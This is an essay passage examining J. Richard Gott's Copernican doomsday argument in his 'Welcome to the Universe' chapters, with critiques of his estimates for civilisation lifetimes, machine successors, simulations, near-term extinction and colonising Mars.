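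Brewer and colleagues' own approach also has an odd consequence. If Alice learned she was the last human alive, she would have to lower her estimate of how many people lived before her. They accept this, but expect her knowledge of history to outweigh it, because the 1/N factor is fairly weak evidence, as it is in forecasts of the future. Their result supports Carter and Leslie's method more directly than Gott's rule, because you still have to supply your own prior for N.

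## What Welcome to the Universe keeps and changes, 2016 and after

Gott's next popular account of the argument was "Our Future in the Universe", his chapter in *Welcome to the Universe* (Tyson, Strauss and Gott, 2016), a general survey of astronomy based on the introductory course the three had taught together at Princeton. *A Brief Welcome to the Universe* (Tyson, Strauss and Gott, 2021) is a pocket-sized edition that ends with a version of the same chapter. That version keeps the Berlin Wall, the 95% rule and the limits for Homo sapiens, but drops much of what surrounded them in 2001.

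| | "Report from the Future" (2001) | "Our Future in the Universe" (2021 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Follows four chapters on time travel | Follows a forecast of the universe's far future |
| Examples | More than twenty, from the Pantheon to Gott himself | The Berlin Wall, Homo sapiens, radio civilisations, human spaceflight |
| Mathematics | Delta-t argument, mammal calculation, Bayesian derivation | Delta-t argument, results of the mammal calculation |
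| Defence | The principle's record in astronomy, Broadway forecasts, the Jeffreys prior | A sentence on past tests, two exceptions |
| Advice | Colonise space to improve our chances of survival | The same |

The most important omission is the Bayesian derivation, which Gott used in 2001 to answer anyone who doubted that the formula still holds once you know a thing's age. The 2021 version goes directly from the premise that you are probably in the middle 95% of human history to limits for a species known to be 200,000 years old. Caves disputes this step, but Gott doesn't mention him or any other critic. Gott still says that, without data on the lifetimes of other intelligent species, "arguably this is the best we can do".

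Gott also says less about testing in the abridgement. The 2016 book still gave the results for Broadway plays, while the abridgement says only that the formula has worked for plays, governments and world leaders. The wedding is still an exception, but he now includes a calculation. Applied one minute after the vows, the rule would predict that the marriage will end within 39 minutes.

The chapter begins with the physics of the universe's future. In about 8 billion years, when the universe is 22 billion years old, the Sun will have become a white dwarf. The last stars will burn out after about 10¹⁴ years, and in principle intelligent life could then keep warm beside black holes until the largest evaporate, after about 10¹⁰⁰ years. Even the Sun's end is about a thousand times further off than the rule's upper limit for our species, so if the rule is right, we will almost certainly die out long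 before the universe becomes uninhabitable.

### Civilisations on other planets

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why extraterrestrials hadn't already colonised the Earth. Gott's answer is still that a significant fraction of intelligent observers must live on their home planets. Poundstone writes in *Why Don't We See Signs of Extraterrestrial Life?* that, if so, civilisations much older than ours may have died out instead of spreading, and most species may never live on more than one planet.

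In StarTalk Radio's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III* (5 November 2024), Gott explained the reasoning to Tyson by comparing planets to continents. Humans began in Africa, but most people now live elsewhere, so a random person is probably what Gott calls a colonist. If intelligent species had filled the galaxy in the same way, a random observer would probably be a space colonist, but you aren't one.

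The comparison also shows how the reasoning can fail. Before humans left Africa, a woman living there could have argued that humans would probably never settle the other continents, because if they did, most humans would live on those continents, and she didn't. She would have been wrong. Gott can reply that very few humans were ever in her position, so the method misleads very few people. But she couldn't have known that she was one of those few, and we can't know whether we are.

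In his first paper on the subject, *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, Gott (1993) had already written that we would probably not colonise the galaxy because living things usually fall short of their potential. According to Science Frontiers, he also predicted in the paper that we would find no civilisation in our galaxy advanced enough to surround its star and capture its energy.

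The abridgement updates the odds, using an estimate of 1.8 billion habitable planets in the Milky Way. If humans settled them all, you would have one chance in 1.8 billion of finding yourself on the first. Gott concludes that the chance that we will settle them all is also one in 1.8 billion.

These are different probabilities, and you need a prior to get from one to the other. Suppose you start with even odds between humans staying on Earth and filling the galaxy, with the same number of people on each planet. The chance of filling the galaxy then does come out at about one in 1.8 billion. If you start 99.9% sure that we will fill it, the chance comes out at about one in 1.8 million. The figure depends on a prior Gott doesn't mention, but almost any prior gives a tiny chance if you accept that you are a random observer among everyone who will ever live.

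A forum post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, rejects that condition because nobody can draw a random sample from people who don't exist yet without knowing the future. Gott's defenders can answer that nobody has to draw one. For each possible total number of people, you can ask how probable your own position would be, without knowing which total is correct. The real disagreement is over whether that probability should be one divided by the total.

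Gott also sets an upper limit of 12,000 years, with 95% confidence, on the average lifetime of radio-transmitting civilisations. He uses this limit in the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we could detect by multiplying the rate at which they arise by the average time they spend transmitting. He says the limit took "some fancy algebra", which he omits, but his description is enough to reconstruct a calculation that gives his figure. If the histories of all radio civilisations are laid end to end, with the shortest-lived first, the publication of his 1993 paper falls somewhere along this line.

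- Let y be the fraction of our own radio era that had passed by then. If the era was t years old, it will last t/y years in total.
- Let x be the fraction of the whole line that had passed. That part contains only civilisations that last no longer than ours, and there can't be more of them than there are civilisations altogether. The average lifetime is therefore at most t/(xy).
- If x and y are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that their product is below z is z(1 − ln z). This is 5% when z is about 1/115.

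So the average is below 115t with 95% confidence. Radio was about 105 years old in 1993, counting from Heinrich Hertz's experiments in the late 1880s, which puts the upper limit at about 12,000 years.

Astronomers' estimates range from 10 years to 10 million, with a mean of about 50,000, according to Shermer in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*. Gott's limit is well below that mean, but it is based on only one civilisation and assumes that his paper appeared at a random point in our radio era. In a comment about spaceflight, a Centauri Dreams reader (2012) objected that people are more likely to ask how far along they are at some stages than at others. The same objection applies here, because a civilisation may well start to wonder how long it will last soon after it invents radio. If most papers like Gott's appear early, the early date of his is weak evidence that radio civilisations are short-lived.

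### Why are you not a machine?

You might accept that Homo sapiens will die out and still hope that we leave more intelligent successors. Gott thinks we shouldn't rely on it. He cites Darwin's observation that most species leave no descendant species, and adds that the other members of our family, including the Neanderthals and Homo erectus, are all extinct. (Rodents, by comparison, have 1,600 living species.)

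Gott says we shouldn't count on leaving intelligent machines as descendants either. If most intelligent creatures in the universe's history are machines and you aren't special, he asks, why aren't you a machine? He asked essentially the same question in 1997.

Gott's 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance at each end. By that standard, you should be surprised to be human only if machines outnumber all other observers by more than 39 to 1. A simple majority wouldn't be enough, because if 60% of all observers were machines, 40% would still be something else.

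The effect is stronger with a larger majority. If you think it equally likely that we will leave no machine descendants and that we will leave 1,000 for every human who ever lives, and your reference class includes the machines, then you were certain to be human in the first case but had only one chance in 1,001 in the second. Your probability for the machine future falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If you had started at 99%, it would fall to about 9%. But if your reference class contains only humans, you were certain to be human in both cases, so your probability doesn't change.

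Gott describes intelligent species as those able to ask such questions, and a machine might meet that test. But his argument also requires that you could have found yourself being the machine. If a machine has no experiences, nobody could find themselves being it, however well it reasons. Trillions of such machines could exist without making it surprising that you are human. Gott's question therefore gives us reason to doubt a future full of machines only if those machines would be conscious and belong in the same reference class as us.

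The physicist Raphael Bousso made a similar argument in 2015 on the website Edge. He accepts that we may be unusual in ways we have already measured, such as having ten fingers. But he thinks we should assume that our place in the full history of observers on Earth is typical, because we don't know what it is. He concludes that humans are extremely unlikely to last for many millions of years, with or without the help of thinking machines, and that successors are extremely unlikely to supplant them. His argument depends on how early we are in that history rather than on what we are made of, but the successors still have to count as observers.

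Gott's argument is about how many machine observers there will be, so it doesn't bear on whether machines could wipe us out. If machines killed everyone and left no observers behind, your being human would be no more surprising than if an asteroid had killed everyone.

### Simulated people

In the 2021 edition, Gott also replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks we may be simulated people in an advanced future human's computer. If such simulations become common, simulated people could far outnumber real ones, and you might expect to be one of them. Gott takes his reply from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), so the reply can't have been in the 2016 chapter.

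Poundstone argues that a civilisation able to run these simulations would probably have most of its history after it invented them. If 99% of real people live after the invention, and simulations represent each period in proportion to its real population, then 99% of simulated people also live in a world that has such simulations. You live in a world without them, so you would be unusual whether you were real or simulated. Gott concludes that the whole scenario is improbable. He compares simulations to plays and films, most of which are set in times when plays or films already existed.

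This is an argument against the scenario ever happening, but it doesn't make you less likely to be simulated if it does. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every real one in each period, then 1,000 out of every 1,001 people who seem to live before the invention are simulated.

The reply also depends on which periods people choose to simulate. Bostrom's argument concerns simulations of the simulators' ancestors, and people who want to study their ancestors might simulate mostly the time before simulations existed. Your situation would then be normal for a simulated person. Gott's other point, which he credits to the astronomer David Kipping, doesn't depend on this choice. Nobody knows whether such realistic simulations are possible or practical, and that uncertainty makes it less likely that you are in one.

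### Extinction within a century

Gott uses the rule against pessimists as well as optimists. He says that if humans were going to go extinct in less than 100 years, as some people predict, we would be "very unlucky" to be living at the very end of human history. A 2017 article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project repeats the point.

The rule, applied to the age of a species, gives one that is 200,000 years old a probability of only 100/200,100, or about 0.05%, of ending within 100 years.

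The answer is very different if you count people. If births continue at 130 million a year, another 13 billion people will be born in the next century. If about 110 billion have been born so far, the chance that no more than 13 billion are still to come is 13/(110 + 13), or about 11%. With Gott's own 1993 figures, 70 billion births so far and 145 million a year, the chance is 17%. Being among the last people would be mildly unlucky at most. Births are the better measure for the same reason as in the 1993 estimates.

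Calling it bad luck has a deeper problem. In the Bayesian version, we are more likely to find our species at its present age if it lasts 200,100 years in total than if it lasts any longer. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that we will die out in 100 years and a 50% chance that we will last another million. Finding that the species is 200,000 years old is about six times as likely in the first case, so your probability of extinction in 100 years should rise to about 86%.

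Gott's 0.05% comes from the Jeffreys prior, which spreads the probability over an enormous range of durations and leaves very little for the next century. Someone who predicts early extinction because of nuclear weapons, for example, is using a different prior, and how long we have already existed gives them no reason to become more hopeful. The argument is much stronger against optimists who expect us to last for trillions of years, because we would then be extraordinarily early in our history.

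### The case for Mars

Gott still advises colonising space, starting with Mars. By 2021 human spaceflight was 60 years old, so under the rule its funding had an even chance of lasting at least another 60 years. He thinks that would be long enough to set up a colony, but wants to move quickly in case it isn't.

The colony Gott has in mind is small. In 2007 he argued that we could establish a self-supporting colony within 45 years without launching more material than we had in the previous 45. He later estimated, according to Centauri Dreams, that we could deliver 2,304 tons to Mars in 48 years. In *Why humans must leave Earth* (2007), Gott cites the physicist Gerard O'Neill's calculation that a sealed colony would need at least 50 tonnes of stores per person. At that rate, 2,304 tons would supply about 46 people. On StarTalk he talks of sending between eight and 30 people and letting the population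 grow.

Gott hopes that a colony would double our long-term survival prospects, which is the most that one colony as safe as Earth could do. If each planet independently has a 1% chance of keeping people alive until some distant date, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 75%, only 1.5 times the chance with Earth alone. The benefit is smaller if the colony is more fragile than Earth or needs supplies from it.

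Monton, who defends the rule, agrees that self-sufficient colonies should be a major priority. Centauri Dreams quotes his warning that Gott's forecasts shouldn't make us fatalistic, because we can act to improve our chances.

Tyson told Gott that he would like humans to live on two planets because it would be fun, but that he had never liked the survival argument. He argued that anyone able to ship a billion people to Mars and make the planet habitable could, with less effort, deflect an asteroid or repair the damage we have done to Earth. He also doubted that people on one planet would let those on the other die.

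Gott answered that nobody needs to send a billion people, since a few can have descendants. He compared Tyson to the *Titanic*'s passengers, who were reluctant to leave a comfortable ship for small, dangerous lifeboats. He is right that a small colony would cost far less than remaking Mars. But if Earth were lost, the colony would have to survive without help, and O'Neill's figure covers only the stores needed to establish it.

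Gott then said that whatever wipes us out may take us by surprise. Tyson conceded that this was the only argument he could accept, because you can't prepare a specific defence against a threat you haven't foreseen. Gott had made the same case years earlier, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Space Exploration*. He agreed that we should do everything possible to protect Earth, but said we might not be smart enough to know which precautions would save us. Tyson's objection still holds for the dangers we can foresee, because protecting Earth may well be the cheaper way to survive them.
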